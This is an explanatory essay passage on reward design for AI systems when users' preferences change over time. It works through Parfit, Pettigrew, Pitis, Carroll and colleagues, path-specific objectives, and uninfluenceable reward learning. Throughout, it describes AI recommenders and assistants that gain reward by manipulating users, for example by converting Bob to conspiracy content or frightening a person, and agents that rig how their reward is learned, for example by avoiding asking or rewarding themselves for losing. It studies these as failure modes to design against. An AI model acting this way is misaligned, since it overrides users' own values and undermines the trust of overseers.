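A developer who records both natural Bob's objection and influenced Bob's later approval has two verdicts on the same behaviour. Initial reward uses only the objection, and final reward uses only the approval. The alternative is to use both and decide how much weight to give each.

### Present aims and lifelong interest

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit contrasted two theories of what a person has most reason to do. On the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever best achieves what they want now. On the self-interest theory, they have most reason to do whatever makes their whole life go best for them, and no part of that life matters more because it is nearer. If Alice's strongest desire tonight is for fast food, she should order it on the present-aim theory, but on the self-interest theory she should also consider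 her health at sixty.

Parfit argued that the self-interest theory occupies an unstable middle position, because under it people may favour themselves over others but not the present over the rest of their lives. Its defenders have to explain why reasons can depend on who is choosing but not on when they are choosing. Among the rules for AI systems, replanning for the present self is close to the present-aim theory. Adding up real-time scores without discounting is closer to the self-interest theory, provided that the scores measure how well each moment goes for the person.

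A person's lifelong interest is hard to define if their standard for a good life depends on which life they lead. Suppose you will prefer being single if you marry, and prefer being married if you stay single. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) answers that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it had you never led it. Say that as a married person you would score marriage 4 and single life 6, and as a single person you would score single life 3 and marriage 9. On this view only the 4 for marriage and the 3 for single life count, so marriage is better for you, even though you would envy single people.

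The same comparison favours converting Bob, since influenced Bob gives a score of 100 per step to his life with the conspiracy content, and natural Bob gives 10 to being left alone. The comparison leaves out the −100 that natural Bob gives to life with the conspiracy content, because he wouldn't be living that life.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist also warns that the underlying ideas may be incoherent if desires determine what is good for us and preferences determine what is better. For example, a married person might want to be married but want even more to be single, while the same person, if single, would not want to be single. Judged by desires, marriage is good for this person and single life is bad, yet the married person's preference implies that single life is better.

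### Pettigrew's average, step by step

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, counts the values of several selves when evaluating a single outcome. In one example, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her now. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. She currently scores police work 3 and conservation work 5. If she joined the police, she would come to score police work 10. If she became a conservation officer, her scores would stay the same.

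His argument has six steps:

1. A person is a group of successive selves, and the present self decides on behalf of the group. In a 2021 blog post, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew adds that the present self will hand this power on, just as an earlier self handed it over.
2. The present self can use its own beliefs about the world, because a rational person's beliefs already take account of what they learned earlier. Values don't absorb one another in this way, so the other selves could complain if the present self used only its own.
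3. The group should combine the selves' scores for particular outcomes, and only then work out which option is best.
4. All the selves' scores can go on one scale.
5. The right way to combine them is a weighted average.
6. The present self should choose the option with the highest expected average, where the selves who exist in a possible future are the ones who score it.

If Aneri gives her present self a weight of α, her future self 1 − α, and her past selves nothing, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

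The third step matters because people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both score 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would score a film about the president 3 and a political drama −5, and she is 75% sure that the film is about the president. Noni would reverse those scores, and she is 75% sure that it is a drama. Each expects the film to be worth 1, so both want to go. But the average of their scores is −1 whichever kind of film it is. Pettigrew would have them stay at home, because their agreement rests on beliefs that cannot both be right.

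The average can then depend on how finely outcomes are described, a problem Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Matthias Hild. If the list contains only "see *Washington*", both selves score it 1 and the average favours going. If the list separates the two kinds of film, the average favours staying in. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in so much detail that no past, present or future self would change a score after learning more. This is a demanding requirement for a reward model, which might score "recommend a documentary" without knowing which facts about the documentary the user will care about in five years.

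For the fifth step, Pettigrew argues that a compromise should be no further from anyone's scores than it has to be. We can write each Bob as a pair of numbers, his score for inaction and his score for the content, which gives (10, −100) for natural Bob and (−100, 100) for influenced Bob. A compromise that took the higher score for each action would be (10, 100). Its straight-line distance is 200 from natural Bob and 110 from influenced Bob. An average with a quarter of the weight on natural Bob is (−72.5, 50), which is closer to both, at 171 from natural Bob and 57 from influenced Bob. Pettigrew uses a theorem that for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to everybody, and that this is never true of a weighted average.

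The theorem is sound, but it doesn't help choose the weights, since every weighted average passes the test. It also assumes that a good compromise is close to everyone's numbers. Someone who thinks natural Bob's objection should work as a veto has no reason to accept this assumption.

### The threshold for Bob

The simplest way to apply the average to Bob is to let both selves score every step, whatever state he is in. Let w be natural Bob's weight. Showing the content beats inaction at each step if

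−100w + 100(1 − w) > 10w − 100(1 − w).

This simplifies to 200 > 310w, so the system shows Bob the content when natural Bob's weight, w, is below 20/31, or about 0.65. Equal weights fall below this threshold because influenced Bob prefers the content by 200 points, while natural Bob prefers inaction by only 110.

If influenced Bob's scores double, his lead becomes 400 and the threshold rises to 40/51, or about 0.78. A designer who chose w = 0.7 would protect natural Bob with the original scores but not with the doubled ones. Doubling one self's scores has the same effect as doubling that self's weight relative to the other's. So a weight has no definite meaning until the designer has fixed the scale of the scores, and an argument that both selves deserve equal respect supports w = 0.5 only if a point is worth the same to each of them.

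Unlike this simple version, Pettigrew's own rule scores each future using only the selves who exist in it. If the system always does nothing, influenced Bob never exists, so that future scores 10 per step. If the system always shows the content, both Bobs exist at some time and the future scores −100w + 100(1 − w) per step. The table gives the weight w below which showing the content scores higher than doing nothing under each version.

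| Influenced Bob's scores | Both Bobs score every future | Only Bobs who exist in a future score it |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Doubled | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Lowered by 90 points each | 0.65 | Influence never wins |

The last row shows that Pettigrew's rule, like real-time reward, depends on the zero point of each self's scale, because influenced Bob scores only one of the two futures. Pettigrew therefore concludes that the selves' scales must share a zero point as well as a unit.

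The simple version also never ranks an option lower when two selves agree that it is better. Real-time reward can, and so can Pettigrew's rule if the new self scores everything much higher than the old one would.

### Finding a common scale

A standard way to measure a single self's preferences starts by assigning arbitrary numbers, say 0 and 100, to the person's worst and best outcomes. If Aneri is indifferent between getting an outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, that outcome scores 60. But this method can't show whether a score of 60 for her today is as good as a score of 60 for her in ten years.

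One proposal, the zero-one rule, scores each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Applied to Bob's two options, it makes each Bob's lead 1 and the threshold 0.5. It would do so even if influenced Bob barely cared about the content, so it erases differences in intensity that the scale should reflect. Pettigrew objects that the rule also makes people's scores depend on what they imagine. Each time a man imagines a worse torture, that torture becomes his new 0, and his scores for other outcomes, such as eating lemon ice cream, rise.

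John Harsanyi suggested using empathy, by asking whether you would rather be one person in one situation or another person in a different one. Applied to selves, the question would be whether it is better to be natural Bob left alone or influenced Bob with his videos. Pettigrew doubts that people can answer accurately when the other self is very different, which is when they most need an answer.

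A third method is to find outcomes that both selves value equally and use them to align their scales. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever, yet value the complete outcomes differently because they also include her job. As a police officer, she values every outcome involving police work more than she used to. The amount of value that the better flavour adds may be unchanged, which would align the units of the two scales but not their zero points.

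Pettigrew's own method compares changes in liking over time with differences in liking at a single time. Aneri might judge that her liking for a certain life as a police officer has changed by as much as the gap she used to feel between that life with chocolate ice cream and the same life with vanilla. Two such judgments fix both the unit and the zero. They require less of her than an absolute measure of intensity would, but her later self still has to remember how strongly her earlier self felt. Aneri can perhaps do this, but Influenced Bob now thinks that his earlier self was duped, so he is less reliable at remembering how much that self minded.

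### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, and those he accepts are closer to moral duties. He argues first against the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to base any decision on what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's counterexample, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values changed, and she now wants to study particle physics. A university offers her a place, which she would not have got without those sacrifices, and on the same day friends invite her to join a band.

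Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Pettigrew argues that she is even obliged to, because she has justly benefited from someone else's sacrifice, and that Blandine has a similar obligation to her past selves. The obligation grows with the size of the sacrifice and is weaker if the person had no choice about receiving the benefit. The condition about choice partly answers an objection from Robert Nozick, who held that nobody may hand you a book and then take your money to pay for it.

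The cases differ in an obvious way, because the grandmother died with her hope intact, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves never gave up anything and ceased to exist still wanting to be musicians. This reply works only for someone who accepts the first step of his argument, that a person is a group of selves. On the ordinary view that Blandine is one woman who changed her mind, the comparison with the grandmother is much weaker.

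Some apparent changes of value need no averaging. Pettigrew discusses a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. Pettigrew suggests that the man's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with the usual link between values and actions. Alice's request for fast food could be similar. If she still cares more about her health than about the burger, refusing serves her present values as well as her past ones. But an assistant that sees only the request can't easily tell whether her values have changed or she is just tempted.

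Pettigrew's other main consideration is how closely two selves are connected through shared memories, beliefs and values. He takes this from Parfit, who held that such connections often matter more than being the same person. This connectedness is a reason to give next week's self more weight than the self thirty years from now.

L. A. Paul's objection concerns the scores. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, argues that we cannot accurately imagine and evaluate a transformative experience in advance, so we have no value for it to use in the calculation. Pettigrew treats the missing value as another uncertainty. Suppose Aneri thinks there is a 60% chance that she would come to score police work 10 and a 40% chance that she would keep scoring it 3. With equal weights on her present and future selves, police work has an expected score of 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.1, just above the 5 for conservation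 work.

She could base those probabilities on what has happened to other recruits. Paul replies that someone who chooses a life from statistics about other people is not choosing authentically, because they are not relying on their own grasp of what it would be like. An assistant has only outside evidence anyway, and may have a lot of it, so ignorance of the future self is a smaller problem for it than for Aneri. Authenticity is a larger concern, because the assistant would be steering Aneri by a forecast of her own values that she can't check against her own experience.

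### Weights that change with the chooser

If the present self gives itself extra weight, the next self will do the same, so the weights shift when one self replaces another. Suppose both Bobs score every step and whichever Bob is present gets a weight of 0.7. While Bob is natural, the natural Bob's weight w is 0.7 and the system leaves him alone. If a friend converts him, w drops to 0.3, and the average behaves like the replanning rule, which makes such accidental changes permanent.

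A person whose weights shift can also lose money. Pettigrew imagines someone who in the morning would rather have a ticket for *Hamilton* than one for *In the Heights*, but by the afternoon prefers *In the Heights*. They pay a little in the morning to get the *Hamilton* ticket instead, then pay again in the afternoon to switch back, and end up with a ticket they could have had for nothing.

Giving every self the same weight at all times would prevent this. Pettigrew rejects it as a requirement because people would then have to act on the values of selves with whom they share few memories or concerns, and their own decisions would feel alien to them. He also denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational, since they may have no reason to expect anyone to offer them that particular pair of deals. This argument seems fair for theatre tickets but weaker for an assistant that handles millions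 of purchases, because sellers would have an incentive to look for such reversals.

A similar problem arises when the selves disagree only about how much the future matters. The economist Robert Strotz studied it in 1955. Suppose a person gives a reward d days away a weight D(d) that depends only on the delay, with D(0) = 1. The person can choose either 10 points on day 10 or 15 points on day 12.

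| Discount function | Day 0: value of the 10 points | Day 0: value of the 15 points | Day 10: value of the 10 points | Day 10: value of the 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + d) | 0.91 | 1.15 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9^d | 3.49 | 4.24 | 10 | 12.15 |

With the first function, the person plans to wait and then abandons the plan on day 10. With the second, they keep to it.

The choice between two rewards separated by a days depends on the ratio D(d + a)/D(d), where D is the discount function and d is the delay until the earlier reward. Since d shrinks as time passes, every pair of rewards is sure to keep its ranking only if this ratio is the same for all d. At d = 0 the ratio is D(a), so a constant ratio requires D(d + a) = D(d) × D(a) for all delays. The only discount functions that satisfy this have the form γ^d, the exponential discounting normally used in reinforcement learning. Discounting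 that depends on calendar dates as well as delays can be consistent without taking this form.

Weights based on psychological connection don't fit the formula. According to Pettigrew, the philosopher Arif Ahmed pointed out that these connections fade quickly at first and slowly later. Most passing thoughts are gone within an hour, but a year from now an extra hour will make almost no difference to the connections that remain. Someone who discounts according to these connections will therefore abandon some of their plans. Pettigrew accepts this and again denies that it is irrational.

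### Evaluators who discount at different rates

Averaging can produce inconsistent plans even when every evaluator discounts exponentially, because the average of different exponential discounts isn't exponential. If one evaluator has γ = 0.95, another has γ = 0.5, and both count equally, the average weight on a reward falls by 27.5% over the first step of delay but by only about 7% between the fifth step and the sixth.

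*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the result with a procrastinator, an agent that either works or plays each day. Its play objective gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play, with discount factor γ = 0.5, and its work objective gives 0.3 for a day of work, with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

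| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, the agent faces the same table and again prefers to play that day and start work the day after. The agent therefore never starts work and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

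Pitis proves that no ordinary reward function can avoid this in general. The theorem asks for a combined preference that meets these conditions:

- The combined preference, like those of the individual evaluators, satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- What it favours today for tomorrow's choice is what it will favour tomorrow.
- It is indifferent between two options whenever all the evaluators are.
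- It is defined for any set of evaluators, and each of them can affect it.

A theorem of Harsanyi's implies that, under the first and third conditions, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the evaluators' values. If the first evaluator is indifferent between two policies and the second isn't, the combined preference between them depends only on the second evaluator, so it must discount as the second does. By the same argument with the roles swapped, it must also discount as the first does. When rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, it can do both if and only if the two discount factors are equal.

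The remedy is to make the weights depend on history by multiplying each evaluator's weight by its own discount factor after each step. In the procrastinator's case, equal weights become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one day. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5, equal weights become 0.77 and 0.03 after five steps, a ratio of about 25 to 1. The system needs to store only one extra number per evaluator, not the whole history.

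The weights that give this consistency are exactly those that carry out the first day's plan, so the first-day self decides everything that follows, much as under initial reward. The impatient evaluator soon has almost no influence, even over pleasures available at that moment. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against using consistency to settle long-term policy, because people should not be stuck carrying out their ancestors' preferences.

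The paper's compromise, historical discounting, blends the carried-over weights with the weights that the current decision-maker would choose afresh. The share given to the carried-over weights is η, a number between 0 and 1. Pitis tests the method on a version of the example in which the agent's taste shifts over the first ten steps from constant play to an occasional day off.

| η | Best plan | Value to the first decision-maker |
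|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first decision-maker gets 97% of the best possible value, and the later ones still get their days off. This works so well because the first decision-maker discounts the distant future and loses little by giving it up. Natural Bob, by contrast, objects to the content at every future step, so if he doesn't discount those steps, he loses a lot by giving the later ones to influenced Bob. The days-off example also fixes in advance how tastes will shift, so the agent cannot gain by changing them.

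### Selves as voters

Social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions, offers other ways to combine the selves. In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (2013), David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia use a Markov decision process to model voters whose rankings change. Each state lists every voter's current ranking, and a policy assigns a decision to each state, so a policy is a voting rule. They look for the policy with the highest long-run reward among those that meet standard requirements for fair voting.

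*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) aggregates directly over people's selves at different times. Its scheme has three parts: a measure of how well each person has done so far, a filter that picks when to check, and a function that combines all the results. In the paper's example, an assistant books dinners for friends with different tastes. It counts how often each friend has eaten at a preferred kind of restaurant and checks the counts after every ten dinners. It then multiplies the counts from all the checks, as if each friend at each check were a separate individual. Economists call this product Nash welfare.

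Suppose two friends share twenty dinners. One likes Thai food and the other likes pizza, and we count the dinners each has liked so far after the tenth and the twentieth. Ten Thai dinners followed by ten pizza dinners give counts of 10 and 0, then 10 and 10, so the product of all four is 0. Alternating gives 5 and 5, then 10 and 10, for a product of 2,500. The sum is 30 for both plans. Maximizing the product therefore keeps either friend from being completely neglected at either stage, which no weighted sum guarantees. The product needs scores that are never negative, so a designer would have to choose a zero point for each Bob, and that choice would affect the result.

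Using the product still leaves the assistant an incentive to change people's preferences. If it could turn the pizza lover into a Thai food lover before the first dinner, twenty Thai dinners would give counts of 10 and 10, then 20 and 20, for a product of 40,000. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy.

A system can also affect the vote by changing who votes. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulate a traffic light that every five seconds polls the drivers approaching a junction and uses their votes to weight goals such as fewer stops or shorter waits. Each driver's preference is fixed, but the electorate changes as cars come and go. Drivers delayed by the light stay in the electorate longer. This may be useful, because it gives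 people with a grievance more chances to express it, but it also means the controller's past decisions help determine the next vote.

Carroll and colleagues identify this kind of influence as the reason aggregating over time is harder than aggregating over people. A friend who loses a vote on tonight's dinner still has the same tastes next week, but if the system converts natural Bob, nobody is left who shares his view. Suppose there are ten steps, each contributing one self with equal weight. If the system always shows the content, natural Bob is present at one step and influenced Bob at nine, so the total is 0.1 × (−1000) + 0.9 × 1000 = 800, compared with 100 for inaction. The equal weights look impartial, but they favor showing the content because the system created the nine selves who approve of it.

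A designer can prevent this by fixing the electorate in advance and letting every self Bob could become score every future. The system then gains no votes by converting him. But the electorate now includes selves who will never exist unless the system creates them. For example, the system might be able to turn Bob into a believer in any of four conspiracy theories. If each believer scored conspiracy content in general as influenced Bob does, equal weights would give natural Bob a fifth of the vote, far below the 0.65 he needs, and the four possible believers would outvote him. The designer could protect him by raising his weight to 0.7, but giving tired Diana the same weight would leave her on the couch.

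## Comparison with what would have happened without the system

A designer who averages over a person's selves has to decide which of them deserve protection. A designer who would rather not decide can instead use the inaction policy as a baseline and ask what the person would have come to want without the system.

Alice's case shows the appeal of this comparison. If she would have tired of her diet by June without any assistant, the change of mind is her own, and the assistant should help her order fast food. If she tires of it only because the assistant soothed her worries, her contentment shouldn't count in the assistant's favour. An assistant that maximises initial reward would refuse the order in both cases, while one that replans would place it in both.

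Carroll and colleagues define three rules that use what would have happened without the system as a baseline. Their examples include Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can persuade Taylor to take up either career, and Taylor then comes to prefer it.

| | Staying stuck | Becoming a cook | Becoming a teacher |
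|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The cook and the teacher each prefer their own career, so no policy is best for all three selves. But all three agree that staying stuck is worst.

### Scoring each step by the person who would have existed

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing:

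U_NS(ξ) = the sum over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where π_noop is the inaction policy. The probabilities act as weights on the selves. The system cannot change these weights, so it gains nothing by replacing a strict evaluator with a generous one. If Alice would have changed her mind by June anyway, her new standard applies from June. If only the assistant's soothing would change it, her old standard still applies.

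Without the system, natural Bob stays natural, so he scores every step and the system leaves him alone. The rule also helps a Bob who already believes the conspiracy theories at the start. Without the system, he would return to his natural state at the second step, so influenced Bob scores only the first. Over ten steps, the best policy shows him the content once, which influenced Bob scores at 100, and then stops, and natural Bob scores each of the other nine steps at 10. Under initial reward, the system would have kept him a believer throughout. However, the improvement depends on the system calculating the baseline only once, at the start. If it recalculates the baseline at every step from Bob's current state, influenced Bob always scores the next step, and the system keeps him a believer indefinitely.

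Without the assistant, Taylor would have stayed stuck, so the assistant is scored by Taylor's preferences while stuck, and it argues for one of the careers. That seems right, but the same reasoning harms Derek. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so ambitious Derek scores every step, and the assistant pushes him into a life he hates. His misery as a poet doesn't count because he would not have become a poet without the assistant.

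The rule can also make a system bring about a bad change that might not have happened otherwise. Suppose Bob has a one-in-twenty chance at each step of picking up the theories from a friend, and would then keep them. By the tenth step there is a 37% chance that he would have become a believer. The weighted score for showing him the content at that step is about −26, compared with −31 for doing nothing, so the system shows it, even if Bob has plainly not changed, because the formula uses the probabilities as they stood at the start. Influenced Bob's preference determines the result despite its smaller weight because it is stronger, so this rule still needs a common scale for comparing the strength of the two selves' preferences.

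### Forbidding any departure from the baseline

Constrained real-time reward lets the person at each step do the scoring, but considers only policies that satisfy

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

where ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states. The system may serve whoever is present, but it may not change the odds of who that will be. This removes the main objection to real-time reward, which was that the system could choose its own judge.

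Bob and Derek are safe under this rule, and a robot that did chores without affecting anyone's tastes could do its whole job. But the rule still doesn't help Taylor, because persuasion would change Taylor's preferences. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

The condition is very strict. An assistant that recommends a novel makes the reader slightly more likely to develop a taste for its author, which violates the condition. A designer could tolerate small departures, but would have to decide how small. The condition also forbids the system from preventing harmful changes. If Bob has a one-in-twenty chance of picking up the theories from his friend, the system is not allowed to lower that chance by showing him evidence against them.

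In other ways the condition is too weak. It compares only probabilities, so it would let a system that could keep the friend away convert Bob itself one time in twenty. As Carroll and colleagues write it, the condition also covers the person's cognitive states only up to the last step, and not the state the system leaves them in afterwards. It therefore forbids nothing in a run of one step, so the assistant could persuade Taylor. In a longer run of the clickbait example, with news as the baseline, the app shows news until the last step and may then show clickbait. Extending the condition to cover the final state would fix this second problem.

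### Acting only when every self gains

The remaining rule allows influence if all the selves accept it. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total when the person in cognitive state θ scores every step under policy π. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody would do better by walking away. Inaction always passes this test, so the rule needs a second condition to favour better policies. The chosen policy must be Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy that passes is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD.

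Both careers pass the test for Taylor, and inaction fails because either career is better for all three selves. The rule doesn't determine whether Taylor should become a cook or a teacher. An assistant whose maker earned a commission from a cookery school could send everyone in Taylor's position there without breaking the rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the choice might be made with a method for sharing the gains fairly, but many such methods require comparing the selves' scores, which ParetoUD otherwise avoids.

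This comparison has an advantage over averaging because each self compares only its own totals, so multiplying influenced Bob's scores by ten or subtracting 90 from them doesn't change the result. Over ten steps, natural Bob's total is 100 under inaction and −10 if the system shows the content once, so he blocks even a single showing. The result is the same whichever state Bob starts in.

The drawback is that every reachable self has a veto. Suppose some policy could turn Taylor into a drifter who is happy without a career. The drifter would prefer inaction to either career, so the assistant would have to leave Taylor stuck, even if it never intended to create the drifter. A system that can change people in more ways faces more vetoes, so it may be allowed to do less. A designer could also give a veto to selves that no policy can reach, such as a perfectly informed Taylor, but each one could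 restrict the system further.

The three rules give different results across Carroll and colleagues' examples. The last column is about the man who drinks less water than he wants to unless an assistant frightens him.

| | Bob, natural at the start | Derek | Taylor, over several steps | Diana, tired at the start | The man who drinks too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Persuades | Leaves her on the couch | Frightens him |
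| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves Taylor stuck | Leaves her on the couch | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Persuades | Leaves her on the couch | Frightens him |

Surprisingly, the most cautious-sounding rule picks the policy that frightens the man. His original self prefers a day on two units of water to a day on one. His anxious self dislikes a day on two units, but would score a day on one unit even lower. Both selves therefore prefer this policy. The anxious self's worry affects its scores for both the policy and inaction, so the worry cancels out when the two are compared. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

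Pettigrew's case of the person nudged into parenthood has the same structure, because the person's earlier and later selves both approve of a change that leads to a lower-scored life. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test of assent before and after a nudge to policies with many steps, and both tests miss such cases. Without a common scale, no rule of this kind can show that a change has made someone worse off by their own successive judgments.

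### Removing the gain from changing the person

A designer can also restrict what the system has an incentive to aim at without constraining the outcome. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method lets an agent affect the delicate part but removes the reward it would gain by doing so.

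They remove what is technically called an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an agent has this incentive if choosing its influence on one thing, independently of its effects on everything else, would matter. For a recommender that earns a point per click, choosing its influence on users' tastes clearly would matter.

A path-specific objective works like this:

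1. The designer chooses a default behaviour and predicts how the delicate state would develop under it.
2. For each action the agent considers, a simulation works out the effects on the rest of the world while the delicate state keeps to its predicted course.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest return in that simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues show that the incentive disappears because the simulation has no causal path from the action through the delicate state to the reward.

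In the simplest test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path" in the simulation, pushing them doesn't clear the short route there, so the agent takes the long one.

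If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time and found that it also takes the short way after knocking the person in by accident. They consider this flexibility useful in many cases. It would be harmful in Bob's case, because an agent that treated his current state as fixed would make an accidental conversion permanent, as replanning does.

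Natural-shifts reward fixes who does the scoring, but the assistant can still gain reward by frightening the man, because he then drinks more and his original self approves. A path-specific objective also fixes the behavior that results from his preferences. In the simulation he stays calm and drinks one unit, so the assistant gains nothing by frightening him.

The result depends on how the designer draws the causal model. If encouragement makes Derek a poet by raising his motivation, and motivation is delicate, the simulated Derek never becomes a poet and the assistant has no reason to encourage him. If the assistant could instead enrol him in a course that made him a poet regardless of his motivation, the gain would count. His misery would then be a side effect, which the method does not prevent.

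Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need to assume what they call stability, which means that side effects nobody aims at are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves amid many influences. But they also describe how stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them, since a recommender with no incentive to change that user would still do so.

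Their own simulation of a news site turned out to be unstable. They used a model by Krueger and colleagues in which readers become more interested in whatever they see. They scored each recommender as if readers' interests had followed a baseline, which came from random recommendations, an assumed trend or the readers' original interests. All three baselines slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But the interests still changed, and did so to some extent even when the site recommended articles at random. Removing the incentive to change readers' interests was not enough to keep those interests stable, at least for these simulated readers.

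Measurement is also a problem. A company can estimate the inaction baseline by withholding the system from some users, but a path-specific objective covering several steps depends on what would happen if the world responded to one action while the person responded to another. No trial can produce a reader who sees clickbait but changes as if they had seen news. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments alone cannot identify these effects, so designers must rely on simulations or extra assumptions.

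### Learning from what the person would have said

If a system learns what to maximise by asking people, it can also gain by influencing their answers. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of a cooking AI that can easily convince its owner to order toast, and so never has to bake a cake.

Armstrong and colleagues define two safeguards for an agent that learns its reward function while acting. A learning process gives each possible reward function a probability based on the history of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy does not affect the expected average of these reward functions, weighted by their final probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can reveal but not change.

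Their agent asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. It can satisfy both conditions, one or neither, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on either career with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable, and so unriggable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
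| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white, with a reward if white wins, or as black, with a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to swap the rewards but keep the sides the same, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

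A riggable process can also lead an agent to avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues put the career agent in a small grid with a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half. The agent therefore takes the money without asking, for an expected reward of 4.9 under those probabilities. By the doctor's reward function, it earns −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

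Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They illustrate this with an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the function is the one the envelope contained an hour ago, the agent cannot change it. If it is the one the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it is the one the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

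Formally, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and computes, for each possible environment μ,

P(R | μ) = the sum over histories h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

The first factor is the probability of a history if the agent had followed the default, and the second is what the original learning process would have concluded from that history. The agent's real actions don't appear, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

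In the grid, the default is to walk to the mother, so the right career is whichever one she would name. An agent that knows she would say "doctor" goes straight to the stethoscope without asking. When the parents' answers are independent, the agent with the new process averages 5.0 points, while the original agent asks the father, who is nearer, and averages 2.45. The construction stops the agent from choosing its adviser, but the designers still make that choice. They chose a default that consults the mother, which is why this comparison treats her answer as correct.

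An uninfluenceable process can still do harm, because it prevents the system from influencing its reward function but not from influencing the person. For example, when the reward function is the one Derek would have reported if nobody had switched the assistant on, the assistant learns about his ambition and pushes him into poetry.

This comparison also makes the system hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must decide much in advance. If Alice talks to her assistant for a year and then gives it a new instruction, the assistant may treat the instruction only as evidence of what she would have said if she had never used it, and that evidence becomes weaker the longer she has used the assistant.

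### What doing nothing means for a feed

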